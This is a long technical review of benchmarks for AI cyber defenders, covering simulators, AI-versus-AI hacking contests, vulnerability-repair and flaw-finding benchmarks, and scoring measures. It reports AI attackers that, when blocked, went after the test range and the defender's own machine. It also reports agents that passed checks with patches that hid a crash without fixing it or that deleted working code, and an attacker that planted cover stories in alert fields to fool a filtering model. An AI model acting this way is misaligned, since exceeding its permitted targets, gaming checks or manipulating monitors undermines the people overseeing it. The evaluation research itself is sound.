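Scores on the fourth challenge are hard to interpret because part of a high score can come from handling a peculiarity of the simulator. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, examined a published defender called KEEP, which checks whether an agent is still busy with its last action before sending it another. The documented observation doesn't include this information, so a competitor who follows the documentation has to track how long each action takes. Switching off the check lowered KEEP's score by about 100 points per episode, almost entirely through penalties for Restore commands sent to busy agents.

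The audit also found that the scores are noisy. The evaluation fixes the simulator's random numbers but not the defender's, and a single different choice by the defender changes what the attacker does afterwards. The defender's randomness accounted for about 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes. Even averaged over 100 episodes, the scores of two identical defenders differed by up to 14.9 points, so a new defender that beats an old one by ten points may be no better.

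A larger problem is that a defender trained in a simulator may not work on real machines. In CybORG, Restore is a single command, but restoring a real server means finding a clean backup, checking it and reconnecting the services that depend on the server. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that fixed lists of actions like CybORG's do not transfer to production systems.

The defender's observations change too. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared two defending programs that detected the same share of attacks until the researchers changed the format of the telemetry. Their results then diverged because of how they interpreted the records, not because they failed to recognise the attack. Both programs were deterministic, so the experiment doesn't show how much a format change would reduce a language model's performance. A language model can at least read an unfamiliar log and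 type ordinary commands, which is why most recent live tests use real operating systems.

### Twenty-three matches

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with undisclosed flaws. Each team ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents in parallel. One agent attacked the opposing team's machine, knowing only its network address, while the second had the administrator password for its own team's machine and had to find and patch the flaws. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team could earn up to 300 points for capturing secrets and 200 for keeping its services running.

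The matches produced 46 team results. The last column gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with each result:

| Outcome | Teams | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3–42.5% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% | 46.5–73.6% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2–67.8% |
| Defender patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9–37.9% |
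| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% |

The defenders did much better than the attackers when only patches counted, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). When a successful defence also requires full availability, the defenders' success rate falls slightly below the attackers', and the difference is no longer significant.

Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. The true difference could plausibly range from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The two sides are also credited for different achievements, since a defender gets credit for patching one flaw out of several, while an attacker needs only one that is still open.

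The individual match results are more useful to a designer. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost availability points, as did 7 of the 21 teams that patched nothing, so patches can't explain all the downtime. The researchers saw defenders change settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

The patches also had no visible effect on break-ins. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). This probably doesn't mean that patching is useless, because some break-ins may have happened before the patch, and a flaw that is easy for a defender to find is also easy for an attacker to find. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to record when each patch and each break-in happened.

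In four matches, neither team found a flaw or got into the other's machine, and both received the full 200 points for availability. Scoring only availability therefore rewards even a defender that does nothing.

The study used one model, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Hack The Box closed this part of its platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches there.

### CyberArena's 466 matches

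A much larger contest, CyberArena, followed a year later. It comes from researchers at 2077AI, three University of California campuses and other institutions, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Twelve combinations of model and scaffold played 466 valid matches.

Each match has three 20-minute rounds. The platform plants new secrets in every round, while the defenders' patches stay in place, so an attacker can't rely on one method for the whole match. A third of the score comes from capturing the opponent's secrets, a third from protecting one's own, and a third from keeping services available. A separate program tests each service's functions, so a defender that blocks all traffic loses points.

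Of the 40 services, 14 come from earlier hacking contests and 26 contain real, published vulnerabilities. The researchers built a flawed and a repaired version of each. They accepted a service only if a sample attack worked on the flawed version but not the repaired one, and both versions passed the functional tests. Designers of similar contests can use the same check to confirm that a correct patch exists for each service.

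OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and the open model GLM-5.3 with 68.5. The other nine models scored between 56.3 and 67.1. Opus 5 may be the better of the top two, since it won three of their direct matches, lost two and drew three. Each score depends on which other models took part, so it doesn't measure the share of attacks a model stopped. Each model also ran in its own scaffold, so the ranking can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

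Speed seems to have mattered a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to its first patch was 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the others. In one match against Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol captured the opponent's secret after 0.7 minutes and had patched its own copy of the service by 1.2 minutes. Opus 4.8's analysis was arguably better, since it found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it installed all three repairs together after 18.9 minutes, long after GPT-5.6 Sol had captured its secret.

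The researchers also compared attacks with and without an opponent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the 40 services when nobody defended them. In the third round of real matches, they captured secrets from those services only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time. The opponents' patches surely explain some of this drop, but each model also had to protect its own services, which left less time for attacking. A run in which the opponent attacks but never patches would separate the two effects.

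Across the twelve combinations, skill at attack and skill at defence had a correlation of 0.85. This doesn't show that an attack score can substitute for a defence score in other settings. In these contests, both sides have copies of the same flawed service, so a defender that finds an attack can test it on its own copy and fix the flaw. The accounting firm's agent can't defend this way against an attacker who signs in with a valid password.

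### The claim that defenders cut attackers' success from 100% to 0%

Alias Robotics' April 2026 press release, *Operating cyber defense at AI speed*, announced an "attacker success drop from 100% to 0% under active AI defense". The research behind it is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which the company wrote with the University of Naples and CYBER RANGES, the firm that supplied two of the test networks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that customers can run on their own machines.

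| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 secrets | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 secrets | 0 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Military scenario | all 15 machines | 0 | 0 |

The claim is literally true of the six-machine network and the military scenario. On the 30-machine network with no defender, the attacker captured 67% of the secrets, although the paper's introduction gives 100% for that network too. On the company network, the attacker beat both defenders.

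The first two rows show the most successful arrangements, in which a defender controlled every machine. These defenders set the machines' firewalls to refuse connections by default. On the larger network, this made every server unreachable to customers as well as the attacker. The researchers counted only captured secrets and compromised machines, so this didn't hurt the defender's results. In CyberArena, the defender would have lost the points for availability. With a defender on only one machine, the attacker still captured 4 of the 6 secrets on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the large one.

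The attacker's failure to take any machines in the military scenario is also less impressive than it looks, because the test with Opus 4.6 as defender lasted less than seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole network, and it took only three machines in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. For attacks of similar length, the fairer comparison is therefore roughly three machines taken without a defender and none with one.

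The alias2-mini defender also got a zero, though it did little that could have stopped the attack. It put firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls, and watched the internal network while the attacker was working on the outer one. The researchers attribute this result mainly to existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-ins. Opus 4.6 did better, detecting the attacker within 32 minutes and blocking it 16 minutes later, but the same protections also helped it.

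The defender's failure on the company network shows the most about its judgement. Opus 4.6 changed all the passwords in the central sign-in system but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had logged commands containing one of the new passwords. The attacker signed in to the monitoring system, read the password and took over the network. The defence still slowed the attacker, which needed 12 hours instead of 4. The drop from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence, since one of the two undefended sessions also ended at 6 after some workstations crashed. Alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine after four hours.

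On the company and military networks, the defenders started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a full description of the network and its administrator passwords. A company's own agent would have most of that information but would seldom get a head start. The accounting firm's agent begins at 2:10, when the attacker has been inside for ten minutes. To reuse this design, the firm would need to start the defender after the break-in, add simulated employees who notice blocked services, and repeat each condition several times.

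It would also need to keep the two sides' computers apart. When the defence blocked them, some attackers in the study went after the range itself, including the defender's machine and the platform that ran the network, so the researchers had to add explicit limits on what the attacker could target.

### How human exercises keep score

Military exercises have dealt with the availability problem for years, because a team that unplugs its network fails its mission. In Locked Shields, NATO's best-known live exercise, defending teams must keep services running and report incidents while a human team attacks them.

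The UK's Defence Cyber Marvel works in a similar way. The 2026 exercise involved more than 2,500 people and up to 40 teams over five days. Referees scored system availability, detection of attacks, incident reporting and restoration of systems (Garside, *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*). Each score penalizes a different shortcut. A team loses points for availability if it shuts down the network, for detection if it blocks everything without looking, for reporting if it removes an attacker without telling anyone, and for restoration if it isolates a server and leaves it isolated. An AI test could score the same four things, with the model reporting incidents to a human analyst.

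The organisers also weakened the defenders' tools. Garside, whose employer, Elastic, supplied the security software, writes that the company switched off automatic blocking for most of the exercise. It also disabled a feature that would have found most of the attackers' hidden programs. Otherwise the trainees would have had little to do. Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, kept automatic blocking on, which makes sense for measuring an attacker. Someone testing an AI defender could run the test both with and without automatic blocking.

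AI systems have begun to enter such events. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* mentions earlier work by Dijk and colleagues on using language models to automate a defending team in Locked Shields. In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a regional round of the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where the organisers attack student teams live. These events allow direct comparison with people under the same rules. But one good placing is weak evidence of a model's skill, because an annual exercise gives each team a single result and human attackers may attack some teams harder than others.

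### Choosing the attacker

A designer can use a script, a human or an AI model as the attacker. A script follows the same rules against every defender and costs almost nothing to repeat, but it has only the responses its author wrote. A skilled human can change plans and exploit a defender's habits, but costs far more and won't attack the same way twice. An AI model can adapt at moderate cost, but its weaknesses may differ from those of the criminals the defender will face.

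The choice of attacker can affect the result more than the choice of defender. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) found this when it compared pairs of attackers and defenders on simulated networks of up to ten nodes. Some of its attackers acted at random, while others had learned from experience. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), trained defenders beat hand-written ones, but their performance fell significantly when they faced a trained attacker. A defender that scores well against a scripted attacker may therefore do poorly against a trained one.

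AI and human attackers respond differently to decoys. A decoy is a fake file or password that no legitimate user needs, so any use of it raises an alert. Horizon3, a security company, found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, thinks this is because models learn from public security data and target what they recognise.

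If those rates applied at the accounting firm, a fake administrator password on the laptops would expose about 16 of 20 AI attackers but only 7 of 20 humans. A test with only AI attackers would make the decoy, and any agent that relied on it, look about twice as effective as they would be against people.

The figures warrant caution because Horizon3 sells automated attack testing, and the newspaper doesn't say how skilled the humans were or whether they attacked the same networks as the models. A model warned about decoys might also behave differently, and Antani concedes that a capable attacker may recognise them.

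AI attackers may also get stuck after breaking in. The same article describes a study by Ensign InfoSecurity in which all ten frontier models broke into a test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. If the attacker gets stuck at that point, the test can't measure how the defender responds to a stolen administrator password. The designer can avoid this by giving the attacker that password at the start of some runs.

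The accounting firm could use its script to compare models, then test the best one or two against an AI attacker and a hired human, and report the three results separately. The firm should keep the AI attacker's model version and instructions the same across tests. If it upgrades the attacker, a defender that has not changed will appear to get worse.

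## Testing whether a model can find and repair vulnerable code

Testing code repair doesn't require a live attacker. If a particular input crashes a flawed program, the tester can run each model's repaired version on that input and see whether it still crashes. More of the scoring can be automated than for any other defensive task, because a computer can rebuild and run a program thousands of times, while a person or another model has to judge whether an intrusion report makes sense.

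Finding a flaw and repairing it are worth scoring separately. Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it or fix it, so a model that scores well on discovery could help attackers as much as defenders. A sound repair mainly helps defenders, although attackers can sometimes work out the flaw from the update and exploit it on machines that haven't been updated.

### Five checks on a repair

A tester can check a repair in five steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

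| Check | How the tester does it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | Compile the code with the patch | Almost any bad repair |
| The known triggering input no longer works | Run it several times, since some flaws appear only now and then | A patch that blocks only this input |
| Existing tests pass | Run the project's own test suite | Damage to features that no test covers |
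| New inputs do not reopen the flaw | Generate variants of the triggering input | Routes to the flaw that the generator never tried |
| A reviewer finds the cause removed | An expert traces the crash to its cause and reads the patch | The reviewer's own mistakes |

Testers usually produce the new inputs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. But a repair can pass all these checks and still leave the flaw reachable by another path, as *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out. Expert review is usually reliable but too slow for a large backlog.

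Tests that a project's developers wrote alongside their own repair can replace part of that review. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP's range() function takes two endpoints and returns the values between them. A faulty check sometimes treated endpoints of different types as text, so range(9.9, []), whose second endpoint is an empty list, crashed the program.

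PHP's developers replaced the faulty check. A more defensive patch leaves the check in place and raises an error just before the crash unless both endpoints are text. Both versions build, run the triggering input without crashing, and pass PHP's existing tests. In range(9.9, '0'), the zero is text, and PHP is supposed to convert it to a number and count down from 9.9. The developers' version does this, but the defensive one raises an error and fails the test that the developers added. PHP receives web form input as text, so the defensive patch could break pages that worked before.

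Le and colleagues collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects and tested three Claude models on them:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Of the Opus 4.7 repairs that stopped the crash, 32.7% failed the developers' test. Some of those repairs may be sound, since the test can require a detail that was not in the bug report. Existing tests barely distinguish the models.

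The model's instructions also affect the result. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, it stopped the crash for 23 of the 25 bugs in those projects, up from 18, but its fixes passed the developers' test for only two more bugs. A benchmark that counted only crashes would have recorded a 20-percentage-point improvement.

Agents often write their own tests, sometimes in the same file that the developers' test has to change. The scorer then can't install the developers' test and marks a correct repair as a failure. These collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Restoring the original test files before installing the developers' test prevents them.

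### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest contest in this field, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code and wrote repairs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
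|---|---|---|
| In the code | 63 | unknown |
| Found by at least one team | 54 | 18 |
| Repaired | 43 | 11 patches supplied |

The teams repaired 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they found, but DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. Some coverage gives lower rates because DARPA initially counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The rates combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what any single system could do.

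DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the average cost of about $152 per task as the cost per successful task. A task could be a repair, a triggering input, a judgement on a bug report or a set of linked findings, so $152 isn't the average cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models. Dividing the total by the 43 repaired planted flaws and the 11 patches for real ones gives about $6,600 each. That figure includes a lot of duplicated work by rival teams, so a company running one system might pay much less.

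DARPA says the scoring favoured quick repairs and the analysis of bug reports. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the contest, give the exact rules:

- A repair earned 3 to 6 points, a triggering input 1 to 2, and a correct judgement on another tool's bug report 0.5 to 1. Immediate answers earned the maximum and last-minute ones half of it.
- A team could earn up to 7 points for correctly linking its findings on one flaw, or lose up to 7 for a wrong link.
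- Each repair had to withstand the triggering inputs that all the teams had found, which gave the organisers a cheap supply of new inputs.
- A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were accurate, 6% of its challenge score if half were, and 13% if only 40% were.

The survey has several authors who work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the rules and results come from the organisers' records.

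The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that models couldn't recall a published repair. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw, which gave systems a chance to raise false alarms. The scoring penalised these lightly, and a system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score. That suits a contest that wants teams to experiment, but a maintainer who has to read every report would find such a system far more than 6% worse.

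The systems remained useful after the final. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software by the end of a follow-up prize programme in March 2026.

### PatchBench and what its automatic checks miss

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the later checks much stricter. It began with an existing benchmark that tested each patch only against the original triggering input. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of that benchmark's tasks when running GPT-5.6 Sol. Across three agents, about a quarter of the patches were also extremely similar to the developers' published ones, which suggests that the models remembered them.

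The new benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, moved each flaw into a newer version of its project, and altered the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fits. They then wrote a correct reference repair by hand. A model's patch has to stop every input found by fuzzing from triggering the flaw, give the same results as the reference repair on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

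| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops all triggering inputs | Passes every automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (winner of the DARPA final), updated models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

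The stricter checks change the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

In 81 tasks, Codex's patches stopped the original crash but failed a later check. In 41 of these, it had added a check to the code near the crash without fixing the cause. Buttercup, another system from the DARPA final, once stopped a crash in a network-analysis program by deleting the block of code that reads details of encrypted connections, so the program could no longer read them.

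Strict checks could also reject good repairs, so the researchers read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of results on harmless inputs. None of the 18 had fixed the flaw. Review also showed that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left the cause of the flaw partly in place. Removing these patches, about nine of 126, lowers Codex's score from 59% to 55%.

The gap is larger when the automatic checks are weaker. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which 16% to 38% of patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code passed all automatic validation but were wrong. A tester who can't review every patch could have an expert read a random sample of those that pass and use the error rate in that sample to correct the score.

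PatchBench uses deliberately difficult flaws, so its scores don't mean that 40% of ordinary repairs by GPT-5.6 Sol are bad. *SoK* (2026), a survey of models' skill in vulnerability research, reports that partners in OpenAI's Defense Factory, a production system for repairs, rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. But the rollback rate can miss patches that leave the flaw reachable, because people roll back a fix when they notice that it broke something, and these patches cause no visible trouble until somebody exploits the flaw.

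### Benchmarks for finding flaws

A discovery benchmark has to count missed flaws and false reports as well as correct reports. CyberGym, one of the best-known tests in this area, mostly avoids having to do this. At its Level 1, the model receives a description of a known vulnerability and has to produce an input that triggers it. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) describes this level as close to saturation among frontier systems. A near-perfect score there doesn't show whether a model would have found the flaw without the description, or how many false reports it would have made.

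depthfirst, a security company, built dfbench to measure those things. It contains 910 published vulnerabilities in 253 examples, and an agent has to search the code without a hint. The published results chart the share of vulnerabilities found against the cost per task, on scales that run from 20% to 70% and from $0.30 to $100. A buyer can therefore see whether a more expensive model finds enough extra flaws to justify its price.

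Precision is harder to measure because a reported flaw that isn't in the answer key may be real but previously unnoticed. dfbench tests precision on 27 examples and counts only reports about a file with a known flaw. The file must belong to a popular project and have gone at least nine months after the repair with no changes and no reports of another flaw. depthfirst reasons that researchers search hard around a known flaw, so such a file probably holds no others. Its researchers also reviewed unexpected findings from the early runs by hand, and the corrections changed measured precision by less than 5%. The method is sensible, but it can't measure how many false reports an agent makes about the rest of the program.

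Models that found more flaws tended to have lower precision. GPT-5.6 Sol searched thoroughly and reported many problems that looked plausible in the code but required unlikely conditions or had little effect. Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped after one or two ideas, which gave it higher precision. When depthfirst asked agents to recheck old flaws after the code had changed, longer reasoning made them more likely to wrongly report that a repaired flaw was still there.

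The company sells dfs-large1, which competes with the other systems in its results. It also keeps the test examples private, which protects them from ending up in training data but prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

### Findings on real code

Maintainers of real software have reported the same precision problem. curl is a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers, and its code is among the most heavily tested in the world. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a scan of 178,000 lines with Claude Mythos Preview, which he obtained through one of Anthropic's access programmes for defenders. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a later scan by an Anthropic service for open-source projects, though he doesn't know which model it used.

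| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed by curl | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity. The November scan's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, but 91% if all real problems count. curl has also been raising its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the first figure. A benchmark should report both percentages, because a team that wants cleaner code would value that scan much more than a team that has to treat every report as a possible emergency. One of the four worthless reports proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

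*SoK* reports that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from another search, which covered different code. curl's own maintainers judged the Mythos Preview findings, and they rejected three of them because the project's documentation already described the behaviour. An outside reviewer could easily overlook that documentation.

The single vulnerability in May is also weak evidence of how many flaws remained. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced repairs for 22 vulnerabilities in the October release, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward. Some may have entered the code after May, but the scan probably missed others. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was markedly better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, which left fewer easy flaws to find.

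Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is more enthusiastic. The company, which protects and delivers websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and found it much better than other models at combining small flaws into a working attack. It did not simply ask the model to find vulnerabilities, because a single agent covered too little of the code. Instead it built a process with eight stages:

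1. Map the program and list places to search.
2. Run about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one area.
3. Have a separate agent try to disprove each finding.
4. Search again where coverage was thin.
5. Merge findings that have the same cause.
6. Trace whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside.
7. Use the reachable flaws to start new searches in the affected programs.
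8. Write a structured report.

Cloudflare considers the sixth stage the most important. That stage would also have rejected many of the plausible but harmless reports in dfbench. The company deliberately set the search to report too much and relied on the later stages to remove the noise. It doesn't publish how many findings each stage removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the quality came from the model. A tester could find out by running the same model with and without the stage that tries to disprove findings, then comparing precision, missed flaws and cost.

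Both organisations still needed people for repairs. Stenberg writes that some patches from the November scan were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few went out that fixed the original bug but quietly broke other code. Cloudflare says some security teams now aim to install a repair within two hours of a flaw's publication, but a team whose test suite takes a day can do that only by skipping the tests. A benchmark that rewards fast repairs should therefore include the time needed to run the tests.

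## Scoring a defender

For code repair, one number, the share of flaws that a model fixed, can capture most of the result. Other defensive tasks need several numbers, because a defender can miss attacks, raise false alarms, act too late, interrupt the company's work or cost too much. Improving one often makes another worse. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used Google's Gemini 4 to filter alerts from a large simulated network. False alarms fell from 33 a day to three, but 12 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected no longer reached an analyst.

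### Seven measures

| Measure | Definition | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Malicious items found, divided by all malicious items | Threat hunting, investigation, finding flaws in code |
| Precision | Correct reports, divided by all reports | Detection rules, code scanning |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless items reported, divided by all harmless items | Sorting alerts, deciding whether an agent may act alone |
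| Time to detect | From the attacker's first action to the first correct report | Live incident response |
| Time to contain | From the attacker's first action until the attacker can do no more harm | Live incident response |
| Availability | Share of the time, or of users' requests, for which services work | Incident response, code repair |
| Cost per solved case | Cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by cases solved | Choosing between models that are good enough |

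Recall depends on what the tester counts as one item. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Every approach missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. But all 225 belonged to one four-day attack and nearly all came from noisy scans of a website, so an agent that escalated one of them might have exposed the whole attack. Only two of the 225 concerned the attacker gaining administrator rights, and an agent that missed both could still have a recall of 99%. Canale measures recall per attack and precision per alert, which is closer to what a SOC cares about.

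Time measurements are also easy to distort. If the clock starts at the alert, a slow alert doesn't hurt the defender's score. A run in which the defender never notices the attack has no detection time, so the median over successful runs can improve when a model fails the hardest runs. It is safer to report the share of all runs in which the defender met a deadline. At the accounting firm, the deadline is 2:35, when the upload starts.

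A fast agent may also act on every alert. *OpenSec* (2026) warns that a model could classify 94% of alerts correctly and still take containment action on 97% of them. In its tests, GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, before the attacker moved to another machine, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent the first 70% of the run investigating. To judge which behaviour is better, a tester also needs to know how often each model isolates healthy machines.

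### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose a model finds 90% of malicious records and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its precision depends on how many malicious records there are to find:

| | Test with many attacks | Quiet network |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious records | 2,000 (2%) | 10 (0.001%) |
| Correct reports | 1,800 | 9 |
| False alarms | 980 | about 10,000 |
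| Precision | 1,800 of 2,780 (65%) | 9 of about 10,009 (0.09%) |

The model is equally good in both columns. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On the quiet network, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from the example's 1% to about nine in a million, roughly a thousandth as high, for half the reports to be correct.

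A test enriched with attacks can therefore measure recall, and it can also measure the false-alarm rate if its harmless items resemble real ones. Its precision applies only to its own mix of attacks and harmless items, but a tester can estimate precision on a real network by putting the two rates and that network's base rate of attacks into the formula.

Tsegai and colleagues' own system, AIDA, shows how large the correction can be. Separate agents in AIDA propose a verdict, challenge it and make the final decision. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. Its published scores imply that about 95% of the alerts it passed to analysts were real, and that it wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At the accounting firm, where two of 200 daily alerts are real, the same rates would give a precision of about 45%. The firm's analysts would still receive only four or five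 alerts a day, which they could easily check. A company with 50,000 alerts a day, two of them real, would have about 600 false alarms to check.

However, the 1.2% may not carry over to the firm. Three detection rules, one of which fires on every successful email login, produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the test. Few of those alerts would be as hard to judge as the travelling partner's sign-ins at night. The attack alerts were also easy to separate from the harmless ones, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that flagged every alert from those two rules would have found 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. Writing that program requires the answer key, but testers have the key and should try such shortcuts before testing a model.

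Small tests also can't establish a very low false-alarm rate. If a model flags none of 1,000 harmless records, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (roughly three divided by the number of records). At that rate, a million harmless records would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

### Recall within a false-alarm budget

Since analysts can check only so many alerts, a tester can fix the number of false alarms they will tolerate and ask how many attacks the system finds within it. The system ranks its alerts by how suspicious they are, and the scorer works down the list until the false alarms use up the budget. Canale did this for several detectors, none of which used a language model:

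| Detector | Attacks found in total | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, each matched against single records | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Those rules and others, combined per account or machine | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, also combined across linked accounts and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

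The fixed patterns have the highest recall, but they raise one false alarm for about every 90 records, close to the 1% in the earlier example. Even with 100 false alarms allowed per day, they find only 1% of the attacks. Adding a limit like this would also fix a pass mark such as Simbian's, which sets no limit on false alarms.

The measure slightly overstates a system's performance because the scorer uses the answer key to choose the alert threshold. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three simulated networks and then scored seven others, the combined detectors found about as many attacks as before but raised more than ten false alarms a day on two to four of the seven. Network size also affects the score. With ten times the people and traffic, one of the combined detectors found 32% of attacks within the budget instead of 62%.

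These figures come from one author's simulator, which records every layer of the network and links every account to its machines. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the same methods found the attackers within budget only once.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A defender who handles each incident correctly with 95% probability has a 36% chance of getting through 20 incidents without a failure (0.95^20), so an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

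Tests of attackers therefore often count a task as solved if the model solves it at least once in *k* tries, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for a success rate of *p*. A test of defenders should also report how often the model succeeds in all *k* tries, which has probability *p*^*k*. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, the two measures soon differ enormously:

| Tries | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
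|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 11% |

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. Canale let an automated attacker write cover stories into fields that the filtering model would read, such as a note that an operations team had authorised a debugging tool. The attacker saw only the model's verdict and could try again. Against a smaller Gemini model, it got 22% of the remaining attack alerts closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have closed 86%. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% closed on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

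Some alerts evidently fooled the model easily and others hardly at all. The average doesn't show this difference, so a tester should publish the results for each incident. A model that always solves the same 16 of 20 incidents has the same average as one that solves each of the 20 with 80% probability. But an attacker can beat the first model every time by using any of the four kinds of incident it misses, though its owner can assign those four kinds to people.

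Results from repeating the same incidents are also weak evidence of how a defender will handle new ones. In Canale's recommended design, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 judges only the rest. On three simulated networks, the outcome of 25 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4, which lost none of them, but it lost four on three new networks.

### What ten runs can show

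If a model contains the attacker in 8 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion. The simplest textbook formula gives 55% to 105%, which includes impossible rates above 100%, while the Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the Wilson interval narrows to 71% to 87%.

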